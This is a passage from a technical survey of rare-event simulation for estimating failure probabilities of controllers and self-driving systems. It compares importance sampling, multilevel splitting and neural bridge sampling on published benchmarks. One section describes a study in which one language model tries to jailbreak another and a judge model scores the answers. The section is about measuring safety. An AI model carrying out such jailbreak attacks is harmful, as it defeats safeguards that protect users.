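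The variance somewhat overstates how many more queries the small shifts require. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, under a condition that often holds in large systems, the number of draws needed is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the distribution of interest. For rare events, that distribution is the operating distribution restricted to failures. The small shifts add $\delta^2/2$ per variable to $D$, so by this measure 500 of them multiply the number of queries by $e^5$, or about 150. With 2,000 variables the factor is $e^{20}$, almost 500 million. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), the computation often becomes large with, for example, 20 variables, and several disconnected failure regions make it harder still.

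### A highway test with 500 variables

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a whole self-driving system. The simulator reproduces about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with the car under test and five others. The other cars' drivers are neural networks trained to imitate recorded highway traffic. The disturbance consists of the starting positions, angles and speeds of the cars, together with 404 weights of the network that determines how the other drivers behave, about 500 variables in all. The safety score is the smallest time to collision during the run.

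O'Kelly and colleagues let the method move the average of each network weight by at most 0.01 to keep the importance weights stable. This limit also kept the simulated drivers realistic, but it restricted how far the proposal could shift towards failures. The learned proposal boxed the car in and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo, and the researchers report that it speeds up the evaluation by the same factor.

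That factor doesn't count the runs used to learn the proposal. For a controller that relies mainly on lidar (a laser scanner), the method used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn the proposal and another 100,000 runs to estimate the failure probability. At the strictest threshold, where about 12 runs in a million were dangerous, the estimate had a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Naive Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 in a million, so it would have been better for this one measurement. For a controller that drives from camera images, the method used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs for learning and 50,000 runs for the estimate. Based on the reported standard errors, the variance at the strictest threshold was about a fifth of what naive Monte Carlo would have given with the same 70,000 runs.

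Those standard errors are reliable only if the proposal covered all the important failures. O'Kelly and colleagues compare the two methods at four thresholds for each controller, and the cross-entropy estimate is lower in seven of the eight cases. In two of them, the gap is about two and a half standard errors. The thresholds for each controller share the same runs, so the seven results are not independent. Chance may explain the pattern, but missed failure regions would also produce it.

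*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first application of two learned sampling methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found failures where naive Monte Carlo found none. A failure the sampler finds is real even if it has missed others, so an imperfect sampler is more useful for finding failures than for measuring their probability.

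### An upper bound from a learned failure region

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, the source of the car-following test, introduces Deep-PrAE, a method meant to rule out the hidden error. It gives the tester an upper bound on the failure probability that holds even if the first search missed some failures.

The method uses *dominating points*. Suppose the disturbances are standard normal in every direction, and let $a$ be the failure closest to the centre, which is also the most likely one. Draw a flat boundary through $a$, at right angles to the line from the centre. For any failure $x$ on the far side of it,

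$$w(x)=e^{-|a|^2/2}\,e^{-a\cdot(x-a)}\le e^{-|a|^2/2}$$

when the proposal is a normal distribution centred at $a$, so the weights can't blow up there. If some failures lie on the near side, the tester takes the closest of those as another dominating point, and continues until every failure is beyond at least one of the boundaries. Arief and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a mixture of normal distributions centred at all the dominating points is efficient, so the number of queries grows only slowly as failures become rarer. The gust example has two dominating points, 4.75 and −4.75. With half of the draws around each, 540 queries again give a 10% error, and this time the estimate is right.

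The tester has to find all the dominating points but can't read them off a black box. Deep-PrAE handles this by assuming, as mentioned earlier, that any disturbance more extreme than a failure also fails. Here "more extreme" means at least as far out in every variable, in a known direction, so one safe run shows that a whole box of milder disturbances is safe too. The region outside these boxes contains every real failure, though it may also contain safe disturbances.

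The edge of that region is a jagged staircase with a dominating point at every inner corner. The tester could still measure the region's probability directly, but Deep-PrAE first smooths the edge with a neural network. It trains the network to separate failures from safe runs, then shrinks the set of disturbances that the network labels safe until every one lies inside a cleared box. The region that the network labels as failing therefore still contains all the real failures. The edge of this new region consists of flat pieces, so an optimiser can find its dominating points one at a time. Importance sampling then measures the region's probability. The same procedure with the roles of safe and failing runs reversed gives a lower bound.

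Arief and colleagues first tested this on a problem with two variables and two dominating points, where they could calculate the true probability separately ($4\times10^{-24}$ in one version). The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two dominating points, and its estimates were about 50% too low. Its estimated relative error was nevertheless below 5% in all but the most extreme version. (If this is the squared quantity that Arief and colleagues call relative error, the apparent error could be as high as 22%, still less than half the real error.) Estimates from multilevel splitting were 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method with two normal distributions was accurate, but a tester would have to know that two were needed.

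Deep-PrAE's bounds enclosed the true value in every version, even though it learned from samples generated by the single-normal method, which had missed half of the probability. Without the neural network, the upper bound was still valid but up to a hundred times higher.

In the car-following test, with 10,000 samples per method, naive Monte Carlo found no crashes, so there was no true value to compare the other methods' estimates with. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with one normal distribution both gave stable estimates, but the cross-entropy method with 64 normal distributions gave a higher one, which suggests that those two estimates were too low. The network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

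Arief and colleagues say that Deep-PrAE could check whether the version of the car with the weakest brakes has a crash probability below one in 100 million, using 1,000 runs that take about 400 seconds. They say naive Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months, but that estimate is too low. At 0.4 seconds per run, 3.7 months allows 24 million runs, and a car that crashes once in 100 million runs would most likely complete them all without crashing. By the rule of three, certifying that limit takes 300 million runs, or almost four years.

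The upper bound depends on the assumption that harder braking by the lead car never turns a crash into a safe run. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of the first five throttle settings and found no exceptions. This is good evidence, but the plots cover only a few slices of a 15-dimensional space. Exceptions elsewhere are easy to imagine, because a lead car that brakes harder early on also slows the car behind it, which then has less speed to lose later. The method has no guarantee for tasks where the assumption fails.

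Even when the assumption is true, the bound may be far too high. The theorem on its tightness includes a margin around the cleared boxes that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of runs in the first stage and $d$ is the number of variables. With 15 variables, halving this margin takes about 33,000 times as many runs. The bound was much tighter in the experiments than the theorem guarantees, but only the theorem's guarantee applies to a new controller.

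### Bounds that hold for a limited number of runs

A tester who can't assume anything about the shape of the failure region can still get a valid upper bound by limiting the weights. In April 2026, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* combined two known ideas to do this. The tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the disturbances from a learned proposal and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed $W=1/(1-\alpha)$. With weights limited in this way, the empirical Bernstein bound applies after rescaling, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

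$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\,W,$$

where $\hat V$ is the observed variance of the weighted results.

This corrects the false confidence. Suppose the tester in the two-fault gust example draws half of the gusts around 4.75 and half from the operating distribution. After 540 runs, the estimate will almost certainly still be half of the true value, but the upper bound will be 3.2%, which is correct but useless for certification.

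The bound still requires many simulator runs. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is about $8.6\,W/n$, so certifying a limit of one in a million takes more than 8.6 million runs even with a perfect proposal, and 17 million if half of the draws come from the operating distribution. Naive Monte Carlo needs 3 million runs, provided none of them fails. No assumption-free bound could avoid this growth in runs as the limit shrinks, because the learned proposal might have missed a failure hidden in one of a million cells.

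The bound is more useful for tightening an upper limit when failures are fairly common. With a perfect proposal and $\alpha=0.15$, getting an upper bound within 10% of the true value takes about $100/p$ runs at 95% confidence, compared with about $270/p$ for naive Monte Carlo. The published tests are of this kind. One simulates a quadrotor that fails in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary binomial bound was 1.43%. The weighted bound was valid even though the learned proposal had missed some of the failures.

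Like the fixed-sample bounds for naive Monte Carlo, the formula requires the tester to choose the number of runs in advance. Running importance sampling until the estimate settles can give the wrong value, as it does in the two-fault example. The confidence sequences that Ray and Thakkar use let the tester decide when to stop during testing, even with weighted results, as long as the weights have an upper limit.

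## Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

*Multilevel splitting* moves a batch of runs towards failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Unlike importance sampling, it needs no weights and no proposal distribution, so it avoids the risk that a poorly chosen proposal will miss half of the failures or more. In the ideal case, it measures a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% with about 32,000 queries, compared with 100 million for naive Monte Carlo. Tests on controllers have shown much smaller savings, and naive Monte Carlo usually needs fewer queries if the controller fails more than about once in a thousand runs.

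### Six steps of one tenth

Zuev (2015) explains the idea with coin flips in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. A coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so few people will ever see it happen. But it is easy to check that the next flip after a run of heads is heads half the time, and multiplying 20 halves together gives about one in a million.

For a controller, the steps are increasingly strict thresholds $\tau_1>\tau_2>\dots>\tau_L=\tau$ on the safety score. A run that passes a strict threshold has also passed all the milder ones, so

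$$p=\Pr[S<\tau_1]\cdot\Pr[S<\tau_2\mid S<\tau_1]\cdots\Pr[S<\tau_L\mid S<\tau_{L-1}].$$

The tester doesn't have to know good thresholds in advance, because the runs supply them:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances from the operating distribution and run the simulator on each.
2. Keep the tenth of the runs that came closest to failure. The mildest score among them becomes the next threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the kept disturbances and run the simulator again. Accept a change only if the new run is still past the threshold. Continue until the batch is full.
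4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the batch fails.
5. Multiply the share of failures in the last batch by one tenth for every earlier batch.

In the crosswind example, where the car leaves its lane if the gust is above 4.75, the batches move like this:

| Batch | Gusts in the batch | Tenth closest to failure | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | above 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
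| 2 | above 1.28 | above 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | above 2.33 | above 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | above 3.09 | above 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | above 3.72 | above 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | above 4.26 | above 4.75 | 1 in a million |

If all runs were independent, estimating a probability of one tenth from a batch of $n$ runs would give a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1n)=9/n$. The errors of the six batches would also be independent, so their squares would add up to $54/n$. An overall relative error of 10% requires $54/n=0.01$, so each batch would need 5,400 runs, and all six would need 32,400. Reusing the kept runs as part of the next batch would lower the total to 29,700.

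The tester can also take smaller steps. Norden and colleagues describe a version that discards a fixed share of the batch at each stage. If it discards only the worst tenth, about 20,000 queries are enough in the ideal case, but it needs about 130 stages, which must run one after another.

Norden and colleagues trace splitting back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Reliability engineers call it *subset simulation*, the name Siu-Kui Au and James Beck gave their version in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). They developed it for tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes, where a thousand random variables are not unusual, according to Zuev.

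### Why the runs are not independent

The small changes in step 3 must not distort the operating distribution. If every variable is standard normal, a simple recipe is to replace each value $x$ with

$$x'=\rho x+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh standard normal number and $\rho$ is a little below 1. If $x$ is standard normal, so is $x'$. Rejecting every change that falls short of the threshold then leaves the operating distribution restricted to the region past the threshold, which is what the next batch needs. After a rejection, the old disturbance counts again. For example, with $\rho=0.9$, a gust of 2.5 becomes 2.25 plus 0.44 times a random number, and it stays above 2.33 about 43% of the time. This is close to the acceptance rate of 44% that *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) recommends. Rejected changes still cost a query if the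 tester had to run the simulator to find out.

Irrelevant variables do no harm here, unlike in importance sampling. They simply keep their usual distribution, and there are no weights to go wrong.

The drawback is that a slightly changed disturbance resembles the original. A batch of 5,400 runs descends from 540 kept runs, and if the ten descendants of each are nearly identical, the batch contains little more information than the 540 did. The squared relative error of batch $j$, in which a share $p_j$ of the runs passes the next threshold, is therefore

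$$\frac{1-p_j}{p_j\,n}\,(1+\gamma_j),$$

where $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly the runs are correlated. It is zero for the first batch, which is an ordinary random sample. If it is 3 for the other five, each batch needs 18,900 runs instead of 5,400, and the total rises to about 113,000. The tester can reduce the correlation by making several changes in a row before adding a run to the batch, but every change takes another query. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* describes a variant that draws each batch by importance sampling instead, which avoids the dependence but requires a proposal again.

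### How the cost grows

Let $p_0$ be the share of runs kept at each stage. Reaching a failure probability of $p$ takes $L=\ln(1/p)/\ln(1/p_0)$ stages. Their squared errors add up, so each batch has to grow in proportion to $L$. There are also $L$ batches, so the total number of queries is roughly

$$N=nL\approx\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,(1+\gamma)\,\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of queries therefore grows as the square of $\log(1/p)$. Splitting is efficient by the earlier definition, provided the correlation $\gamma$ doesn't grow as failures become rarer.

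The growth can be somewhat faster because errors carry over from each batch to the next. If one kept run has too many descendants by chance, the next batch starts out lopsided. In the worst case, the errors of all the stages go in the same direction and don't cancel, so $n$ has to grow as $L^2$ and the total as $L^3$. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives an exponent between 2 and 3. Choosing the thresholds from the same runs also biases the estimate, but *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* reports that this bias shrinks as $1/n$ and seems negligible next to the random error.

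The table shows the number of queries needed for a relative error of 10%. The last column assumes that ten small changes make a run practically independent of its parent, and that the tester uses only every tenth run.

| $p$ | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting, independent runs | Splitting, ten queries per new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 10,000 | 3,600 | 20,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 100,000 | 8,100 | 57,000 |
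| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 32,000 | 275,000 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion | 73,000 | 656,000 |

On these assumptions, naive Monte Carlo needs fewer queries than splitting when the failure probability is one in a hundred, but more when it is one in a thousand. Experiments agree well with this. Norden and colleagues, testing a driver-assistance system, found that splitting outperformed naive Monte Carlo only for events rarer than about one in a thousand. Sinha and colleagues found the same on a test problem with a known answer.

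### Neural bridge sampling

Ordinary splitting changes disturbances at random, then uses the simulator to check which changes brought the run closer to failure. Sinha and colleagues, who ran the car-racing test, refined this method into *neural bridge sampling*, which uses more information from each run.

It replaces the hard thresholds with soft barriers. A hard threshold rejects every run that falls short of it, however close the run came. With a soft barrier, stage $k$ samples in proportion to

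$$\pi_k(x)=\pi(x)\,e^{-\beta_k\max\{0,\,S(x)-\tau\}},$$

so a run becomes less likely the further it stays from failure. At $\beta=0$ this is the operating distribution, and as $\beta$ grows, only failures remain. The method raises $\beta$ at each stage just enough to shrink the total of $\pi_k$, called $Z_k$, to about 30% of its previous value. It then measures the shrinkage more precisely by comparing the two batches:

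$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}=\frac{E_{k-1}\left[\sqrt{\pi_k/\pi_{k-1}}\right]}{E_k\left[\sqrt{\pi_{k-1}/\pi_k}\right]}.$$

The numerator is an average over the old batch, and the denominator is an average over the new one. The estimate is accurate if the two distributions overlap enough. The product of these ratios plays the same role as the product of tenths in ordinary splitting.

Because the barrier has a slope, the method can use gradients to move each disturbance. The operating distribution pulls the disturbance towards likely values, and the gradient of the safety score pulls it towards failure.

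The method is called "neural" because, after each stage, it trains a neural network to stretch and bend the space until the current batch looks like a plain bell curve. This warping makes a long, thin, curved region round, so the ball can cross it easily. It also makes neighbouring stages overlap more, which reduces the error of the ratios.

With $N$ runs per batch, $K$ stages and $T$ moves per run at each stage, the method takes

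$$N(1+KT)+2KN$$

queries, each of which returns a score and a gradient. The term $2KN$ pays for the warping. For a batch of 1,000, with 10 stages and 8 moves, the total is 101,000. The authors prove that the cost for a fixed relative error grows as the square of $\log(1/p)$, as in ordinary splitting, but the proof assumes large batches and enough moves for the runs to become independent.

### Six tests with about 100,000 queries

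Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on six problems and gave each method the same number of queries. Their main text gives this number as 50,000 to 100,000, while the appendix lists 71,000 to 111,000. They published squared relative errors from ten trials, and the table shows the square roots. The "Naive, expected" column is $1/\sqrt{pn}$, calculated with the appendix's numbers.

| Test | Failures per million runs | Naive, expected | Naive, measured | Ordinary splitting | Neural bridge, no warping | Neural bridge |
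|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable formula | 3.6 | 158% | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 16 | 79% | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 69% | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Car racing, first controller | 25 | 66% | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Car racing, second controller | 9.5 | 102% | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The rocket has to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, and 100 random numbers determine the wind during its 20-second descent. The engineers want fewer than one failure in 100,000 landings. The two designs, which differ in the thrust of their correcting boosters, both miss this target. Naive Monte Carlo could confirm this only for the worse design, but neural bridge sampling confirmed it for both, so the engineers would know they need a larger pad or a better rocket. Ordinary splitting also did well, despite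 the 100 variables.

Ordinary splitting did badly on the mountain car problem, which has only two dimensions. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to get over a hill. Its controller is a small neural network, formally proven to succeed when the car starts at rest. The researchers gave the car a tiny random starting speed and counted a run as a failure if it earned less than the 90 points that the proof guarantees. Ordinary splitting had a measured error of 74%, compared with 49% for naive Monte Carlo.

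Ten trials are too few to prove that splitting is worse, since the true error of naive Monte Carlo is 79% according to the formula. But splitting clearly lost the advantage it had with the rockets. The mountain car's failure region is thin and sharply curved, so most small changes fall outside it and the runs stay near their parents. Gradients alone helped only a little. Warping helped more, cutting the error to 31%.

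Ordinary splitting had no clear advantage in the car-racing test either, with errors of 90% and 101%. The simulator draws images, so it couldn't supply gradients, and neural bridge sampling had to get them from a learned approximation of the score. The errors for neural bridge sampling, 35% and 48%, are still large. They also leave out any systematic error, because the reference values were too uncertain to measure it.

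On the two-variable formula, naive Monte Carlo would need about 500 times as many queries as neural bridge sampling to get the same error. The factor is about 47 for the first rocket, between 6 and 9 for the second rocket, the mountain car and the second racing controller, and 2 for the first racing controller. These figures are rough because each is based on ten trials.

### Failures without near misses

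Splitting works only with a safety score that worsens as a run approaches failure. If the simulator returns only pass or fail, all the safe runs in the first batch tie, so the tenth selected as closest to failure is a random tenth. The next batch is then no closer to failure than the first. The tester is doing naive Monte Carlo with correlated runs, which is worse than using independent ones.

A score that works for one kind of failure can miss another. Suppose the car in the crosswind example drifts gradually out of its lane in wind from the left. Wind from the right has no effect until the gust passes −4, when a sensor cuts out and the car swerves off the road. The score is the car's smallest distance to the edge of the lane. The true failure probability is about 33 in a million, and the sensor accounts for almost all of it.

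With 5,400 runs in the first batch, there is an 84% chance that none has a gust below −4. The tester then keeps only strong winds from the left, and small changes that stay past the thresholds cannot lead from there to the other side, so the final estimate is one in a million. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one run has such a gust. That run fails at once, so the tester keeps it at every selection and its descendants fill the later batches. The tester then reports about 190 in a million. The average over many evaluations is correct, but about five in six evaluations agree on an estimate that is 33 times too low.

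If the car drifts gradually in both directions, splitting handles both, because the first selection keeps runs with strong winds from either side. But later batches can't cross from one side to the other, so chance alone changes how many runs each side has. With small batches, one side can lose all its runs. Norden and colleagues warn that the number of runs and how freely they move limit which kinds of failure splitting discovers. Splitting's estimates were also too low in the Deep-PrAE tests.

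### A complete driver-assistance system

Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial system that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways. They ran the whole system, including its camera networks, in the driving simulator CARLA. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds on a kilometre of highway with five other vehicles. The weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour varied at random. The safety score was the smallest time to collision, and a value below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, whether or not the cars touched.

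OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or one failure per 1,250 miles at the speeds in the test. The reference value came from about 160,000 naive runs, which would contain only about 16 failures, so it is uncertain by about 25%. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so a real car might avoid some of these crashes.

Splitting alone reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10 compared with naive Monte Carlo at the same number of runs. The researchers then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even counting the queries for the splitting stage. Splitting finds failures without a proposal, and the learned proposal then produces independent runs. However, the proposal will probably also miss any failure region that splitting missed.

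The failures fell into four groups, which differed mainly in the weather (sun or rain) and the cars' relative speed. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software didn't account for this enough and accelerated into that car. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the problem.

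### Restarting runs partway through

A tester can save the simulator's state when a run gets close to failure and continue from there several times with new random numbers. In the car-following test, if the gap shrinks to 10 metres after 30 seconds, the tester could make 20 copies of that moment and draw new throttle settings for the rest of each run. The copies continue independently from the same past, so the tester doesn't need to make small changes to a whole disturbance. This method works only if the simulator can restart from a saved state and randomness keeps entering during the run. For example, if a humanoid's only disturbance is its starting pose, every copy would behave identically.

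*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) applies this to wireless networks. A follow-up, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026), works out the errors and replaces the simulator with a learned one. The system under test is a simplified network with a queue of unfinished work. It fails if delays rise above a limit, such as 100 milliseconds, and stay there for five seconds. The score combines the current delay with how long it has been above the limit, so it keeps rising until the failure. The thresholds are fixed in advance at meaningful points, such as when the delay first exceeds the limit.

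Fixed thresholds are easy to interpret, but one of them may be too hard to reach. If a run has a 1% chance of getting to the next threshold, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail, and the estimate is then zero. López and Azarbahram therefore keep making attempts at each threshold until at least 20 have passed it or the total budget runs out.

That budget is 5 million time steps, enough for 4,167 complete runs. Naive Monte Carlo can't report any failure probability between zero and 1 in 4,167, or 0.00024. Splitting with four stages and at least 100 attempts at each can report values down to about one in 100 million, but being able to report such small values doesn't make its estimates accurate. By the paper's formulas, stopping after 20 successes at each of four difficult stages gives estimates about 20% too high on average, with a typical random error of about 50%. Subtracting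 one from each count of successes, as in the stopping rule for naive Monte Carlo, would remove most of the bias. Here too, splitting did better than naive Monte Carlo only for failures rarer than about one in a thousand.

The learned simulator is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, trained on 20,000 runs of the original. Its failure probabilities closely followed the original's, and splitting could again reach rarer failures than naive Monte Carlo. A fair count of simulator queries would include those 20,000 runs.

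### Learning a score where none exists

For some systems, nobody knows how to write a graded score. An image classifier either misreads a digit or doesn't, and a chatbot either gives a harmful answer or refuses. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from examples. A neural network turns each input or answer into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how close that list is to those of known failures. Splitting uses this measurement as its score.

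They first tested SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits with random changes to the images. The true error rate was about 4 in 1,000. SCARCE's estimates were within 1% of that on average, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 9.6 in 1,000. They attribute the overestimate to a badly set threshold, so the result doesn't show that conventional splitting must fail here. SCARCE also used more queries, about 660,000 to 715,000 compared with 447,000. Splitting is hardly needed for errors this common, because naive Monte Carlo can measure a rate of 4 in 1,000 to within 10% with about 25,000 runs.

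The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. One language model tried to jailbreak another, and a third judged whether the answers were unsafe. The ruler was based on the judge's internal activity. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

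These jailbreaks were rare mainly because the researchers assumed that few users were attackers, such as one in a thousand. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers multiplied this rate by the assumed share of attackers. A tester could measure the success rate with at most about 2,000 conversations and do the same multiplication. The method also needed new calibration data when the style of attack changed. The error was about 42% with the old calibration and 2.9% with a new one.

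SCARCE is also hard to apply to a very reliable controller, because the tester needs examples of failures to build and calibrate the score. If the controller fails once in a million runs, collecting even ten failures by naive Monte Carlo takes about 10 million queries.

If each stage's estimate is not too high on average, SCARCE guarantees at most a 5% chance that the final estimate is more than 20 times the true value, even if the tester stops early. But certification requires protection against estimates that are too low, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A score that misses an entire kind of failure could still lead the tester to approve an unsafe controller.

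## Learning where failures lie from weaker controllers and cheaper models

A program that predicts where a controller fails has to learn from examples of failures, and a reliable controller produces very few. Testers can get examples from other sources, such as earlier, weaker versions of the same controller. In a test with a simulated humanoid, using them cut the number of runs needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 33. Estimating how often the humanoid failed took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000, a much smaller reduction in proportion.

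### Learning from earlier versions

The humanoid in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* falls about once in 110,000 runs. Even 300,000 runs would contain only about three falls, too few to train a neural network to predict falls from the starting pose. The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting don't solve this problem, because each run returns only pass or fail.

The researchers used falls from training, when a controller still falls often. They had recorded the starting pose and outcome of each training run. They discarded the earliest runs, when the controller fell very often, and kept the last 200,000. On these they trained a predictor, a network that estimates the probability of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise that the training procedure was adding to the controller's actions. To use the predictor on a finished controller, the tester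 enters that controller's stage and noise level.

This works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one. In the simplest case, the probability of a fall is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends only on the pose $x$ and $h$ only on the version $\theta$. A version that falls 100 times as often then gives 100 times as many examples of dangerous poses per run. The predictor may still get $h$ badly wrong for the final version, which hardly ever falls, but this does no harm because the tester only needs to know which poses are more dangerous than others.

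To search for a failure, the researchers draw 10,000 random poses and simulate only the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall. If the humanoid stays up, they draw another 10,000 and try again. They draw new poses each time because the predictor might be wrong about the pose it ranks as the worst. The median number of simulator runs needed to find a fall was 33 with 10,000 poses per draw, 11 with 100,000, and 173 with 1,000.

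### Why the best proposal uses a square root

To measure the failure probability, the tester needs importance sampling with a proposal that favours dangerous poses. The ideal proposal described earlier assumes that the same disturbance always leads to the same outcome. Here the tester chooses only the starting pose, and more randomness may enter during the run. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a run from pose $x$ ends in a fall. Then $p$ is the average of $f$ over the operating distribution $\pi$. With a proposal $q$, a run that ends in a fall contributes $\pi(x)/q(x)$, so

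$$E[Z^2]=\int\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2 f(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int\frac{\pi(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a lower limit on this quantity:

$$\left(\int\pi\sqrt f\,dx\right)^2=\left(\int\frac{\pi\sqrt f}{\sqrt q}\,\sqrt q\,dx\right)^2\le\int\frac{\pi^2 f}{q}\,dx\,\int q\,dx=E[Z^2].$$

The last step uses the fact that $q$ integrates to 1. The two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to $\pi\sqrt f$, so the best proposal weights each pose by the square root of its failure probability.

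For example, suppose that one pose in a million always leads to a fall, and that one pose in a hundred leads to a fall once in 10,000 runs. Each kind adds one fall per million runs, so $p$ is two in a million, and naive Monte Carlo needs 50 million runs for a relative error of 10%. If the tester knows $f$ and weights the poses by it, a 10% error takes 500,000 runs. Half of those runs are mostly wasted, because they go to poses that always lead to a fall. Weighting by $\sqrt{f}$ instead sends 99% of the runs to the poses whose outcome is uncertain, and 255,000 runs are enough.

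How many queries a proposal can save depends on how strongly the starting pose determines whether the controller fails. If the pose fully determines the outcome, $f$ is always 0 or 1, so taking its square root changes nothing, and a perfect proposal needs only one query. If every pose is equally dangerous, the best proposal is the operating distribution itself, and the tester gains nothing by choosing poses.

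The researchers draw a pose from the operating distribution, keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, where $\hat f$ is the predictor's output, and simulate only the poses they keep. Each fall counts as $1/\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$. They then multiply the average over the simulated poses by the mean of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over many random poses, which requires no simulation. If $\hat f$ is twice as high as it should be everywhere, the errors cancel and the estimate stays the same.

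### Why search gains more than estimation

The researchers also tested a car in a racing simulator, where each run uses a randomly shaped track and a failure is a collision with a wall. The search figures below are medians over five controllers. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

| Test | Find a failure, naive | Find a failure, with predictor | Estimate $p$, naive | Estimate $p$, with predictor |
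|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor cuts the number of simulator queries needed to find a failure by a factor of over 3,000, but the number needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only 34. For driving, the factors are 200 and 15. The savings in computing time are smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Finding a fall took an average of 77 hours with naive sampling. With the predictor, it took an average of 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which makes the whole search about 61 times faster.

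A search can stop at the first failure, so it can keep simulating the kind of pose that the predictor rates most dangerous, even if the predictor overlooks every other dangerous kind. An estimate of the failure probability has to account for all of them. If the predictor underrates a dangerous kind of pose, the estimator rarely simulates it, and the few falls that occur there get very large weights, which makes the estimate erratic. Estimating the humanoid's failure probability takes about five times as many runs as finding one fall when both use naive Monte Carlo, and about 450 times as many when both use the predictor.

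The researchers argue that their estimator must be sampling all the important failures, since it would otherwise have been far less accurate. The argument is convincing because they compared its estimates with a reference value from 20 million naive runs. A tester without such a reference can't rule out that the estimator has missed a whole group of failures, as in the crosswind example.

### When weaker versions fail differently

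Suppose that halfway through training the controller learned to recover from a backward lean but started tripping when its feet were close together. The predictor would then direct the search to backward-leaning poses, which are now harmless, so those runs would be wasted and the estimate would probably be too low.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* acknowledges this risk and gives some reasons why it might be limited. The predictor learns from weaker controllers, so it usually overrates the danger of a pose. The humanoid's predictor also compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones from training and gives a higher probability of a fall when none is very similar.

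As a further safeguard, the researchers suggest running naive Monte Carlo alongside the predictor. If the naive runs produce several failures, the tester uses the naive estimate, and otherwise the predictor's. This never takes more than twice as many runs as naive Monte Carlo alone. It limits the number of runs wasted on a bad predictor but does little to correct the predictor's estimate. If the tester adds 15,000 naive runs of the humanoid, there is an 87% chance that none of them ends in a fall, so the tester would nearly always rely on the predictor. With no falls in those runs, the tester could still conclude with 95% confidence that the humanoid falls less than once in 5,000 runs. This bound doesn't depend on the predictor, but it is 22 times the true rate.

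The savings also depend on who does the testing. A developer already has the training runs, so learning from them takes no new queries. An outside tester who had to make the 200,000 humanoid training runs would need 215,000 runs in total, which is still less than half of what naive Monte Carlo takes. For the driving test, an outside tester would have to make the 150,000 training runs that the predictor learned from, far more than the 11,000 runs that a naive estimate needs.

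### Weakening a language model on purpose

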